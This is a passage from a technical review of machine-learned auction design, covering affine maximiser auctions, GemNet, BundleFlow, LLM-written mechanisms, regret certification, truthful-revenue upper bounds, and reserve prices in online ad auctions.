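| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Item 2 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.57 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

A bidder with values (0.8, 0.5) gets both items, and one with values (0.8, 0.1) gets only item 1. If the second bidder claimed to value item 2 at 0.5, she would get both items, but her gain would fall from 0.13 to 0.04. Apart from rounding, this menu is optimal when the two values are independent and uniform on [0,1], and its expected revenue is about 0.55.

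Training adjusts the probabilities and prices by gradient descent to raise the average payment of simulated bidders. A simulated bidder who clearly prefers an option still takes it after a tiny price increase and pays more. The derivative includes this extra payment but omits the few bidders at the margin who would leave, so training would keep raising prices. Menu-based systems therefore let each simulated bidder choose by softmax, with her utilities as the scores, so that a higher price smoothly lowers her chance of buying. After training, the seller goes back to giving each bidder the option with the highest utility, so the auction is truthful however well the training went.

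### Affine maximiser auctions

With two bidders, separate menus could lead both to choose the same item. An affine maximiser auction prevents this by picking one allocation for everybody and setting prices at which each bidder likes that allocation best.

The seller fixes a list of allocations a₁, a₂ and so on, a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a boost λₖ for each allocation. The score of allocation k is

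S(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ(aₖ) + λₖ,

where vᵢ(aₖ) is the value that bidder i reports for what she gets under aₖ. Let S₋ᵢ(k) be the same score without bidder i's term. The auction picks the allocation k* with the highest score, and bidder i pays

pᵢ = [ maxₖ S₋ᵢ(k) − S₋ᵢ(k*) ] / wᵢ.

A bidder pays for the loss her presence causes the other bidders, measured in weighted and boosted value. With equal weights and no boosts, this is the VCG auction.

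The payment rule offers each bidder i a menu that prices allocation k at [max S₋ᵢ − S₋ᵢ(k)] / wᵢ, which does not depend on her own bid. Her utility from allocation k is [S(k) − max S₋ᵢ] / wᵢ. She can't affect max S₋ᵢ, so the allocation with the highest score is best for her. The same is true for every other bidder, so their choices never conflict.

Myerson's auction for two unequal bidders is a small example of an affine maximiser. One bidder's value is uniform on [0,100] and the other's on [0,200]. Their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 200. Halving these gives an affine maximiser with equal weights and boosts of −50 for selling to the first bidder, −100 for selling to the second and 0 for keeping the item. With values of 80 and 120, the scores are 30, 20 and 0. The first bidder wins and pays 20 − (−50) = 70, the lowest bid that would still have won. The boosts set both the reserve prices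 and the handicap on the stronger bidder.

Sandholm and Likhodedov had tuned weights and boosts for a fixed list of allocations. In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson used gradient descent to optimize the allocations as well, including lotteries. They started with 2,048 or 4,096 random allocations and used the softmax in training, as in RochetNet.

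Allowing lotteries can greatly increase revenue. The researchers constructed a case with four items and two bidders who each want only one, using a value distribution from a proof that lotteries can raise revenue. Over eight training runs, the auctions with lotteries earned 2.06 on average and those without earned 0.84. But with two additive bidders, two items and uniform values, training produced an auction without lotteries. It earned 0.868, compared with 0.833 for selling the items separately. The best auction in a narrower family of affine maximisers, which Tang and Sandholm had already calculated, earns 0.871, so the training missed the best auction in its own family.

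The finished auctions are short enough to read. In the two-item case, only 7 to 10 of the 4,096 allocations won on 100,000 test profiles. The unused ones still helped in training, since runs that started with only a handful of random allocations earned about 0.77. With three bidders and ten items, Curry and colleagues' auction earned 5.345, just above the 5.31 from separate sales and below RegretNet's 5.541. With five bidders and ten items, it did not beat separate sales.

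*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan et al., 2023) addresses this problem of scale with AMenuNet, a neural network that produces the allocations, weights and boosts from public descriptions of the bidders and items. The network does not take bids as input, so the auction stays truthful. The order of the bidders and items does not affect the result, and a trained network can run auctions larger than those it was trained on. The designer must still choose the number of allocations in advance.

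### Revenue out of the family's reach

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if people can have any values, including values for what others receive, every truthful rule is an affine maximiser. Bidders in an auction usually care only about their own items and don't object to getting an extra one. This restriction on values allows truthful auctions that are not affine maximisers, and some of them earn more.

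The loss is easiest to see when bidders' values are related. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, give an example with one item and two bidders whose values always add up to 1. Each value on its own is uniform on [0,1]. One bid reveals the other bidder's value, so the seller can charge the winner all of it, or 3/4 on average. If bidder 1 wins, she should pay 1 − v₂, which falls as her rival's bid v₂ rises. But an affine maximiser with equal weights charges her

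max{v₂ + λ₂, λ₁, λ₀} − λ₁,

where λ₀ is the boost for keeping the item. This price can never fall as v₂ rises. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, which belongs to the family, earns only 1/2.

The remedy is to charge each bidder an extra amount that depends only on the other bids. She can't change it, so honest bidding remains her best strategy. In the example, a second-price auction collects the winner's full value if it adds a charge of max{0, 1 − 2v₂} for bidder 1 and max{0, 1 − 2v₁} for bidder 2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, bidder 1 pays the second price of 0.2 plus a charge of 0.6, which equals her value of 0.8.

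The extra charge can violate individual rationality. If bidder 1's value were 0.3 and her rival bid 0.2, she would still pay 0.8. If the assumed value distribution is wrong, the seller loses revenue in Myerson's auction, but here an honest bidder can also lose money. Sun and colleagues therefore penalise bidders' losses during training. They can also add a final step in which any bidder who would lose money may leave with no items and no payment, so her utility is never below zero and honest bidding is still best.

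Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated values in which one bidder tends to value an item less when another values it more. With two bidders, two items and a strong correlation of this kind, it earned 0.853 before the opt-out step and 0.826 after it. AMenuNet earned 0.748, and a method that uses the correlation for each item separately earned 0.787. With three bidders, ten items and a weaker correlation, the method's lead over AMenuNet after the opt-out step was only 2%. They also prove that the extra charge adds nothing when there is one item, bidders are independent and there are no lotteries. They warn that bidders who understand the charges might collude to lower them.

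### GemNet: separate menus that never clash

Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, returned to separate menus, which can describe any truthful auction with several bidders. For each bidder's menu, one network generates the bundles and another generates the prices, using only the other bidders' bids as input. A menu usually has 300 options. Each bidder gets her best option, so the only remaining condition is that the bidders' choices never add up to more than one unit of any item.

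Suppose training has produced slightly faulty menus for a one-item auction, which offer each bidder the item for 0.02 less than her rival's bid. If the bids are 0.70 and 0.69, the prices are 0.67 and 0.68, and both bidders choose the item. Tossing a coin between them would make the auction untruthful, because bidder 1 could gain by bidding 0.72 instead. That would raise bidder 2's price to 0.70, which is above her bid, and bidder 1 would get the item for certain at her unchanged price of 0.67.

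Training discourages such clashes with a penalty. The score to minimise is

−(average revenue) + λ·Σⱼ max{0, qⱼ − (1 − s)},

averaged over simulated profiles, where qⱼ is the total probability of item j across the options that bidders choose and s is a small safety margin. The penalty makes clashes rare but does not eliminate them. Wang and colleagues accept a trained network for the next stage only if its violation rate is below 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the auction.

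They then remove the remaining clashes by changing prices, working on a grid of possible values:

1. Fix the other bidders' bids at a grid point, which also fixes bidder 1's menu.
2. For every value on the grid that bidder 1 might have, work out what the others would choose, and mark the options in her menu that are still feasible.
3. Find the smallest total price change that makes some feasible option better for her than every infeasible one, at all of those values.
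4. Repeat this for the other grid points, and then for each further bidder, using the menus already changed.

If bidder 2 bids 0.69 in the one-item example, she takes the item whenever bidder 1 bids less than 0.71. Bidder 1 must therefore not buy when her value is below 0.71, and raising bidder 1's price from 0.67 to 0.71 ensures this. A solution always exists, since the program can raise a bidder's prices until she prefers to buy nothing.

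Step 3 is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. These binary variables record which feasible option is best at each value. For two bidders and two items, with 100 grid points for each value, there are 10,000 programs. Each has 548,866 binary variables on average and takes about 9,800 seconds to solve, so solving them one after another would take about three years.

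The trained menus make most of this work unnecessary. At 6,473 of the 10,000 points they are already free of clashes, so no program is needed. For most of the values in the remaining programs, the bidder can keep her original choice, and requiring this cuts the average number of binary variables per program to 38,312. Letting prices rise but not fall cuts it to 373, because options that were already too expensive to choose stay that way. Using a coarser grid where the menus change slowly cuts it to 28. Each program then takes about a second, and the whole set about an hour.

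### From the grid to all values

Real values fall between grid points, where the changed prices might fail. GemNet handles this with safety margins. At every grid point, the bidder's best option must beat every other option by a margin large enough that no move to a nearby value can reverse the order. Limits on how fast the networks' outputs can change make it possible to calculate such a margin. For a grid with spacing ε and m items, the published formula is

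margin = ε + Lₚ·ε + Lₐ·(m·v_max·ε + m·ε²/2).

Lₚ and Lₐ are the fastest rates at which the prices and probabilities in a menu can change with the other bids, and v_max is the highest possible value for an item. The first term covers changes in the bidder's own values, and the others cover changes in her menu. The separate margin s leaves a little of each item unallocated at grid points, so small changes in the probabilities don't oversell it.

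The first term appears too small for additive bidders with three or more items. Between grid points, each item's value can rise by ε/2, so the value of a bundle of three can rise by 1.5ε while the value of getting nothing stays at zero. Using m·ε instead of ε would cover this case but make the price changes somewhat larger. The formula is sufficient for two items.

### GemNet's revenue

Wang and colleagues compared GemNet with AMenuNet and with the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. In every row of the table, the bidders' values for items are drawn uniformly from [0,1]. The bidders are additive except in the last row, where each wants only one item.

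| Bidders and items | GemNet | AMenuNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer | Regret of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2 and 5 | 2.310 | 2.277 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.675 | 1.632 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3 and 5 | 3.124 | 2.801 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |
| 2 and 10 | 1.429 | 1.291 | 1.432 | 0.0049 |

GemNet earned more than AMenuNet in every row. It usually earned slightly less than the approximately truthful systems, whose regret may inflate their revenue. The paper's text gives different GemNet figures for two cases (0.898 for two bidders and two items, and 1.655 for three bidders and three items), but both still exceed AMenuNet's.

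The figure of 3.124 for three bidders and five items is surprisingly high. A seller with ten items could run two five-item auctions side by side and earn about 6.25. The learned auctions that Curry and colleagues list for three bidders and ten items earn at most 5.56, even though they allow some regret. Either those learned auctions earn far less than is possible, or the 3.124 figure is wrong.

The learned rules also show where affine maximisers misallocate items. In the case with three bidders and three items, suppose two bidders value every item at 0.2 and the third values the items at 0.6, 0 and 0.3. AMenuNet gives the third bidder the item she values at 0. GemNet's rule in this case closely resembles the known optimal rule for a single bidder.

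The paper describes its tests as scaling up to 8 bidders and 10 items, but the ten-item auction has only two bidders and the eight-bidder auction has only two items. The eight-bidder auction is the two-valued setting that Yao solved, and GemNet matches his optimal revenue there.

### BundleFlow: menus of bundles

Item probabilities alone don't determine what an option is worth to a bidder when a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its items. An option that includes each of two items with probability 1/2 could give the bidder both items half the time and neither otherwise, or exactly one item every time. An additive bidder values these two lotteries equally, but an airline that needs a landing slot and a take-off slot together does not. Drawing each item independently would remove the ambiguity, but then no option could give items 1 and 2 together half the time and item 3 otherwise.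 With 50 items there are about 10¹⁵ bundles, too many to list a probability for each.

*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) borrows a technique from image generators, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. Each option in the menu has a few starting points, eight by default, each with a weight. A starting point is a list of m numbers, one per item. A function called the flow moves these numbers, and the program rounds each result to 0 or 1, which yields a bundle. Training first adjusts the flow so that it leads to valid bundles from any starting point. It then holds the flow fixed and adjusts the starting points, weights and prices to raise revenue. Since each option contains at most eight bundles, the program can calculate a bidder's utility exactly and pick her best option.

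The tests used one bidder with simulated values from CATS, a standard generator of bids on bundles. With 50 to 150 items, BundleFlow earned 11 to 41% more revenue than the best of four simpler menus. The paper's headline range of 1.11 to 2.23 times the revenue includes comparisons with the weaker menus. With ten items, where a simple menu can list all 1,024 bundles, BundleFlow earned 3 to 9% less than the best alternative.

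Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to lotteries. In one case with 50 items, limiting each option to a single bundle cut revenue from about 604 to 279. But one of the simpler menus, which also had only single bundles, earned 460, so most of that drop must come from a poor search rather than the loss of lotteries.

The published formula for an option's value also needs checking. It multiplies each starting point's weight by a factor for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it. This is correct for a continuous density but not for individual points, which keep their full weight as they move. Unless the program rescales the results, the probabilities in an option may not add up to one, and the revenue figures could be wrong.

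Extending BundleFlow to several bidders would require coordinating their menus so that no two bidders choose the same item. GemNet's price changes could do this in principle, but its grid would need a dimension for every bundle a bidder might value. Wang and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to a general truthful auction for bundles.

### Mechanisms written as code

A menu that a network generates anew for each set of rival bids is still hard to explain to a bidder. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) instead had language models write the rule as a short Python function. A program prompts the model with some earlier functions to produce a better one, then corrects, scores and stores the result before repeating the process.

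The correction, which the researchers wrote by hand, makes the rule truthful. For a one-item auction, the model writes only the function that picks a winner from the bids. The correction then finds the lowest price above which any bid from that bidder would win, and offers her the item at that price. The price depends only on the other bids, so she faces a menu with two entries, buying at that price or declining. If the model's rule is erratic, the price may be so high that she declines, which lowers the rule's score.

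In the first test, the model could write a formula for ranking bidders using each bidder's value and the distribution of that value. GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a function that always returned zero and reached Myerson's virtual value after about 200 rounds. Stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, produced it in one or two rounds and cited Myerson. They had probably recalled it, which would not help with an unsolved problem. Without the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" in its instructions, GPT-4o had to search for the formula, as GPT-3.5-Turbo had.

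In a second test, the code improved on a known rule. Four bidders compete for two identical items in a VCG auction, and the designer wants to return as much of the payments as possible to the bidders without weakening their incentive to bid honestly. The payments average 0.80, of which the known rule returns 0.49. The best code returned 0.58, and code trained to imitate a RegretNet-style network returned 0.59. The network itself returned 0.63, so the readable code performed somewhat worse. In a third test, with one item and two bidders whose values are correlated, the code earned 0.3857, the same as Myerson's auction, and RegretNet earned 0.3878.

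None of these tests involves several different items. The correction for one item works because a simple condition on the winner is enough for truthfulness, and no equally simple condition exists for two. A crude correction, such as selling nothing whenever the rule fails, would usually be possible but could lose most of the revenue. The newest language model Liu and colleagues used dates from January 2025, and they expect better models to improve the results. Such models would write better candidate rules, but somebody would still have to supply a good correction for several items.

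### Generality, exact truthfulness and scale

Each system gives up something in order to keep the rest.

| System | Exactly truthful | Can represent the best truthful auction | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | No | Yes | 5 bidders, 10 items |
| Lottery affine maximiser | Yes | Not always | 5 bidders, 10 items (failed to beat separate sales) |
| GemNet | Yes | Yes | 2 bidders, 10 items; 8 bidders, 2 items |
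| BundleFlow | Yes | Approximately, for one bidder | 1 bidder, 150 items |

GemNet comes closest to having all three, but its guarantee requires much more computation as auctions grow. With 100 grid points per value, two bidders and two items require 10,000 programs that each cover 10,000 possible values. With a third item, both numbers rise to a million without shortcuts. The same exponential growth made the linear program impractical, but in GemNet it affects only the repair of the menus, not the search for them. Sun and colleagues left GemNet out of their 2026 comparison because it was too complex to implement for several bidders.

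## Checking a learned auction

Researchers usually report a learned auction's average revenue and average regret, both computed on simulated bidders. The reported regret can be too low, because a search for profitable lies may miss the best one. The reported revenue can be higher than any truthful auction could earn. Both figures can be wrong for real bidders, whose values may follow another distribution, and neither shows why a particular bidder won.

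### The gain that a search misses

Measured regret falls further below the true figure when the search for profitable lies is less thorough. Ivanov and colleagues trained three kinds of network on five auctions under two regret budgets. They measured regret with 50 search steps per lie during training and with 1,000 steps afterwards. The longer search gave a higher figure in 26 of the 30 cases. In the worst case, RegretNet with three bidders and ten items, measured regret rose from 0.9 to 3.7 times the budget.

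Trying lies that worked against another network can also reveal gains that a search missed. With one bidder and two items, the search on EquivariantNet found an average gain of 0.00071. The lies that worked best against RegretFormer gained 0.00129 on EquivariantNet, so the first search had missed nearly half of that gain.

Proving that no better lie exists requires a different method. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), Curry, Chiang and colleagues took one from research on verifying neural networks. If a bidder's true values and everybody else's bids are fixed, finding her best lie is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are her false bid and the number at every node of the network. The constraints describe how the network computes each node's number from those before it.

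Standard software can solve this problem exactly if every part of the network consists of straight pieces. A common type of node, the ReLU, takes an input h and outputs h if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and a number M larger than h can ever be, four inequalities describe the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, y ≤ M·z, y ≤ h + M·(1 − z).

The constraints force y to equal h when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0. The bidder's gain is a linear function of the network's outputs because her true values are fixed, so the problem is a mixed-integer program. The solver tries combinations of the z variables and discards any group that can't beat the best lie found so far. When no combinations remain, the solver has proved that the best lie it found gives the largest possible gain.

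RegretNet doesn't fit this form because its softmax uses exponentials and its payment multiplies the outputs of two networks. Curry and colleagues therefore had to change the architecture before they could certify it. For example, they replaced the softmax with the sparsemax, which also produces probabilities that add to one but is piecewise linear.

The method scales badly because each ReLU node needs its own z. Two networks, each with two layers of 100 nodes, need 400 z's in total, which allows up to 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰. The solver can discard most of these without trying them, but this gets harder as the networks grow and as bidders can lie about more items. Each program also covers only one bidder at one profile of values, so certifying 10,000 test profiles with two bidders takes 20,000 programs. Average regret over all possible profiles must still be estimated from a sample,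 but a seller can calculate the likely sampling error, unlike the error from lies that a search has missed.

### A ceiling on truthful revenue

Certified regret doesn't show how much of the reported revenue a truthful auction could collect. To work that out, a seller needs to know the most any truthful auction could earn. Jiang and colleagues compute an upper limit on that amount without knowing the best auction.

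An upper limit on truthful revenue can be calculated from the linear program for a grid of possible values, which has one inequality for every lie. Each inequality is given a multiplier of zero or more. In a truthful auction, honesty does at least as well as every lie, so the margin between them is never negative. Multiplying each margin by its multiplier and adding the results to revenue therefore gives a total at least as large as revenue. The upper limit is the highest total that any rule, truthful or not, could reach.

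For most multipliers this limit is infinite, because the total keeps growing as some payment rises. It is finite only if the multipliers balance at every set of values v that a bidder may have:

f(v) + Σ λ(v′, v) = Σ λ(v, v′) + λ(v, ∅), with both sums over v′.

Here f(v) is the probability of v, λ(v, v′) is the multiplier on the lie of reporting v′ when the truth is v, and ∅ stands for staying out. The equation also describes water flowing through pipes. An amount f(v) enters at each point v from outside, more arrives from other points, and the same total leaves for other points or for the drain ∅. With several bidders, each bidder has a separate set of pipes for each combination of rival bids.

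When the flows balance, all the payments cancel. What remains is the average virtual value of the winners, where a bidder's virtual value for item j is

Φⱼ(v) = vⱼ − (1/f(v))·Σ λ(v′, v)·(v′ⱼ − vⱼ).

Myerson's virtual value is the special case with one item and a flow that moves down the grid one step at a time. At each profile, each item contributes its highest virtual value, or zero if that value is negative. The limit is the sum of these contributions over the items, averaged over the profiles.

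Suppose one bidder values one item at 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. The best truthful revenue is 0.5. If the flow that enters at 1 goes to 0.5 and then to the drain, the virtual value at 1 is 1, because no flow arrives from a higher value. The virtual value at 0.5 is 0.5 − 2·0.5·0.5 = 0. The limit is then half of 1, or 0.5, which equals the best truthful revenue. If the flow at 1 goes straight to the drain instead, the virtual values equal the values and the limit is 0.75, which is still valid but looser.

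With two items, flow can leave a point in many directions, so Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to route it. For each set of rival bids, the network sets the share of the flow at each point that goes to every other point, with at least a tiny share going to the drain. A system of linear equations then determines the amounts. The flows always balance, apart from rounding errors, so the limit is valid even if poor training makes it loose. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower the limit.

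### From a grid to all values

The limits so far apply to bidders whose values lie on a grid. Jiang and colleagues round real values up to the nearest grid point, which raises the revenue a seller could earn. When values are uniformly distributed, a step they call lifting removes part of this excess. Each grid point is the top corner of a small cell, and lifting sends flow from any position in one cell to the same position in the next. These positions are as far apart as the cells' corners, so the subtracted term in the virtual value is the same as at the corner. The virtual value at v is therefore the corner's virtual value minus the distance from v up to the corner.

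Suppose the true value v of the bidder in the example is uniform on [0,1] and rounds up to 0.5 or 1. When v is above 0.5, her virtual value is now 1 − (1 − v) = v, which averages 0.75. When v is below 0.5, her virtual value is negative and adds nothing to the limit. The limit therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and finer grids bring it closer to the true optimum of 0.25.

The published proof for continuous values appears to use a flow that spreads over the whole destination cell, and the formula doesn't hold exactly for that flow. The formula does hold when each position sends its flow to the matching position, so the certified limits should stand.

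The table gives the limits for two bidders and two items with all values uniform on [0,1].

| Grid points per value | Exact optimum on the grid | Network's limit on the grid | Limit after lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.186 |
| 4 | 1.2275 | 1.2276 | 1.042 |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 1.0234 | 0.944 |
| 25 | Too large to solve | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | Too large to solve | 0.908 | 0.892 |

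No truthful auction for this case can earn more than 0.892. GemNet, which is exactly truthful, earned 0.876 in the same paper, 1.8% less. With three bidders and two items, the limit is 1.120 and GemNet earned 1.079, 3.7% less. Much of the gap may exist because the limits are higher than any truthful auction can reach, rather than because GemNet falls short of the optimum. With one bidder and two items, where the optimum is known to be 0.549, a grid with 50 points per value gives a limit of 0.558, which is 1.6% too high. A grid with 200 points per value gives a limit of 0.552.

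The certificate also shows that some reported revenues are impossibly high. The GemNet paper gives two revenues for two bidders and two items, 0.878 and 0.898, and only the first is within the certified limit. CAGraph's 1.111 for the same auction exceeds that limit by 25%. No certificate exists yet for three bidders and five items, where GemNet's reported revenue of 3.124 looked too high.

The computation the method needs still grows very fast, because the final calculation covers every profile on the grid. With three bidders, two items and 35 points per value, that is about 1.8 billion profiles. The appendix mentions a grid of this size in one place and one with 50 points in another, so it is unclear which produced the 1.120.

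Lifting also applies only to uniform values. For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues add a correction to the grid limit, but they describe the correction as loose on coarse grids and don't report the corrected figures. They tested one distribution in which low values are more likely than high ones. For two bidders and two items, their limit is 0.588, and GemNet earned 0.558. But the 0.588 limit is certified only for bidders whose values lie on the grid.

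### Which network earned 0.908

Jiang and colleagues conclude that RegretNet overstates what a truthful auction can earn. They give its revenue with two bidders as 0.908, which exceeds the limit of 0.892 for a truthful auction. They give 1.111 with three bidders, which a truthful auction might be able to earn because the limit in that case is 1.120.

The 0.908 was RegretFormer's revenue. Wang and colleagues printed it in the GemNet paper in a row labelled RegretNet, with a note that the row gives the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. Both the revenue and the regret beside it, 0.00054, match RegretFormer's results in Ivanov and colleagues' comparison. RegretNet earned 0.889 in that comparison and 0.878 in the original experiments by Dütting and colleagues, both below the limit. Another entry in the row, a revenue of 2.437 for two bidders and five items, matches EquivariantNet's result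 in both revenue and regret.

So the certificate shows that RegretFormer's revenue was impossible for a truthful auction, but it doesn't show this for RegretNet. It also doesn't show whether regret explained RegretNet's lead over the older truthful auctions, which earned at most 0.862. GemNet's 0.876 is better evidence, because it shows that most of the lead was possible without any regret.

RegretFormer's figure was high partly because its regret budget was 0.1% of revenue. With a tenth of that budget, it earned 0.861. RegretNet earned 0.825, less than the 0.833 from selling the two items separately. The 0.1% budget allowed RegretFormer to exceed the limit by 1.8%, many times the regret itself.

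A short calculation for one bidder shows how this can happen. Take an auction with apparent revenue R and average regret r. List all its outcomes as a menu, cut every price by a fraction δ, and let the bidder choose, which makes the auction truthful. The price cut saves her more on expensive options. She will therefore never switch to an option whose old price was lower than her own by more than her regret divided by δ. The menu earns at least

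(1 − δ)·(R − r/δ),

which is about R − 2√(rR) at the best δ. No truthful auction earns more than the optimum, so the apparent revenue can exceed the optimum by at most about 2√(rR). RegretFormer's result for one bidder and two items was 0.571 with a regret of 0.00075. The formula allows an excess of up to 0.041, and the actual excess was 0.021. Because of the square root, regret must fall a hundredfold to reduce this allowance tenfold.

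### When the assumed values are wrong

Every figure so far assumes that bidders' values follow the distribution the designer simulated. If they don't, a menu-based auction is usually still truthful but earns less than it could. The two-item menu from the previous section, which charges 0.67 for either item and 0.86 for both, is optimal when the two values are independent and uniform on [0,1].

- If the values are really uniform on [0, 0.8], the menu earns 0.397, while the right menu would earn 0.439. The seller loses about 10%.
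- If they are uniform on [0, 1.25], she loses about 5%. Guessing too low costs less here than guessing too high by the same factor.
- If each value is uniform on [0,1] but the two always add up to 1, the menu earns 0.79. Selling only the pair, at a price of 1, would earn 1.

In the third case, the designer has the right distribution for each item and still loses 21%, because the two values are related in a way she didn't expect. Checking each item's past bids separately would not reveal the problem.

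A wrong distribution can also weaken the protection against lying if the auction is only approximately truthful. Kinds of bidders that are rare in the training data have little effect on training, so their regret can stay high. If all the regret comes from one such kind, and it is ten times as common in reality as in the assumed distribution, average regret is ten times as high as measured. GemNet has a narrower weakness, which is that its proof that bidders never choose the same item covers only values up to the maximum the designer assumed.

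A seller can test her assumption about bidders' values before relying on it. *Safely Learning Optimal Auctions* (Vikram Kher and Manolis Zampetakis, 2025) gives a procedure for this, based on a machine learning approach called testable learning. The procedure takes a sample of values and either returns an auction with a revenue guarantee or reports that the assumption fails. It tests for regularity, which means that the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Many theorems about auctions depend on regularity, including the Bulow–Klemperer theorem on the worth of an extra bidder.

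Kher and Zampetakis first prove that regularity is impossible to test under the original definition of testable learning. To see the difficulty, suppose a bidder's value is 10 million with probability one in a million, and 1 otherwise. A price of 1 earns 1, and a price of 10 million earns 10 on average. A sample of 1,000 values will almost certainly contain only ones, and no procedure could tell from that sample that a seller who charges 1 is missing nine tenths of the possible revenue.

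Their theorem therefore uses a weaker standard. If the procedure accepts the sample, the auction's revenue is high compared with the best possible revenue under any regular distribution close to the true one, though the true distribution may not be regular. If it rejects, the true distribution isn't regular. The same approach gives a test of whether the Bulow–Klemperer theorem applies to a given data set. Another test checks whether one reserve price for all bidders can secure a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue.

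These results don't carry over directly to the auctions that neural networks design. Regularity applies when each bidder has a single value, and a bidder who values several items has no single virtual value that could rise or fall. The designer would have to check her assumption against whole combinations of values. With ten items and only five levels for each value, one bidder has almost ten million possible combinations, far more than a few thousand past bids can cover. Any such test also needs a sample of true values, and bidders may distort their bids if they expect the seller to learn from them.

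### Looking inside the network

A designer can inspect a small auction by plotting it. Wang and colleagues fixed one bidder's values for two items at 0 and 0.6 and plotted what the other bidder receives for each pair of values that bidder might have. GemNet's plot has sharp borders between the regions where the bidder receives different items. RegretNet's shows roughly the same regions with blurred borders, and AMenuNet's lacks the region where the bidder gets only the second item. An auction with five items has too many dimensions to plot.

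*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the internal calculations of CITransNet, the attention network that takes descriptions of bidders and items as input. Its main test was an auction with two bidders and five items. At the layer studied, the network represents each pair of a bidder and an item by 64 numbers, each mixing several kinds of information. Kong and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 64 numbers as a combination of features from a list of 512, using at most 32 at a time. Because few features are active at once, each is more likely to have a specific meaning. When they fed the rewritten numbers back into CITransNet, total payments changed by only 0.0005 on average.

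A language model then described each feature. Using examples of auctions with the feature active and inactive, it wrote a short explanation and chose a related outcome, such as revenue or the share of value that a bidder pays. In a separate session, the model used the explanation to predict whether the feature would be active in new auctions. The feature was active in about half of them. When the model predicted that the feature was active, it was right 63% of the time, and it found 67% of the auctions where the feature was active. Random guessing scores about 50% on both measures, so the explanations are somewhat informative but far from reliable.

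Kong and colleagues next tested whether the features had a causal effect by multiplying each one by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and recalculating the auction. For 165 of the 512 features, the related outcome moved steadily in the direction they had specified in advance. An effect had to be consistent and statistically significant to count, but it could be any size, so the 165 include features with almost no practical influence. The strongest feature they list moved a bidder's gain by 0.24 standard deviations per unit of scaling. Another moved its outcome by 0.0005 standard deviations and was active in only 20 auctions.

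They then searched again for profitable lies in each altered auction. Strengthening a feature significantly increased measured regret for 26 of the 165 features and reduced it for 17. The largest increases came from features connected with what bidders pay and keep. Doubling one feature that raises a bidder's gain also raised average regret by 0.033, many times the regret of a typical trained network. An operator who strengthened that feature to make the auction more generous would give bidders a much stronger reason to lie. Features linked to uncertainty about who wins changed regret by at most a few millionths per unit of scaling, though one of them is among the 17 that reduced it.

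These experiments can show that a feature influences an outcome in one trained network, which may help an engineer decide what to investigate, but they can't rule out that a bidder could gain by lying. Kong and colleagues measured regret with the same kind of search as other researchers, using 20 starting points and 200 steps, so their results also leave out any lie that the search misses. The features also depend on the network. In a one-item auction, 106 features passed the causal test, and strengthening 37 of them raised regret while strengthening 43 lowered it.

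The method also can't be used to tell whether an outcome is a mistake. In one auction that Kong and colleagues examined, the network sold almost nothing and earned about 0.0002. The active features included one for "no trade" and several for payments that take nearly all of a bidder's value. Kong and colleagues concluded that the failure to sell was the main problem to fix. But both bidders valued every item below 0.5, and when values are drawn uniformly from [0,1], Myerson's optimal single-item auction would not sell at such values either. The best rule for five items is unknown, so leaving them unsold may have been correct.

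## Learned auction rules in online advertising

Apart from Yahoo's reserve prices, all the auction rules described so far have been tested only on simulated bidders. Advertising platforms can test a new rule on real bidders, because they hold an auction each time somebody opens a page and can apply the rule to a small share of those auctions.

### Slots on a page

An ad auction sells several slots at once. Higher slots get more clicks, and an advertiser pays only when a user clicks. In the generalised second-price auction (GSP), the platform ranks ads by bid, or by bid times the predicted click-through rate, which is the chance that a user who sees the ad clicks it. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept her slot. With one slot this is the second-price auction, but with two it is not truthful. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks and the second 70, and three advertisers value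 a click at $1.00, $0.80 and $0.20. If all three bid these values, the first pays $0.80 a click and gains $20. If she bid $0.50 instead, she would get the second slot at $0.20 a click and gain $56.

Advertisers in a generalized second-price (GSP) auction tend to bid less than a click is worth to them. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) relies on a known GSP equilibrium in which they do so and everyone gets the same payoffs as under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

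### Reserve prices at Yahoo

Yahoo's 2008 experiment was an early test on live bidders of reserve prices (minimum prices) fitted to data. Myerson's formula for the best reserve holds for any number of slots, but a reserve raises revenue much more when there are several slots than when there is one. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the second slot draws 70% as many clicks as the first. Without a reserve, each bidder can get the second slot for free, so they compete only for the extra 30% of clicks, and the seller earns 0.1. With a reserve of 1/2, the seller earns 0.475. With six bidders and six slots, each drawing 70% as many clicks as the one above, the reserve still adds 45% to revenue, compared with about 0.3% for a single item.

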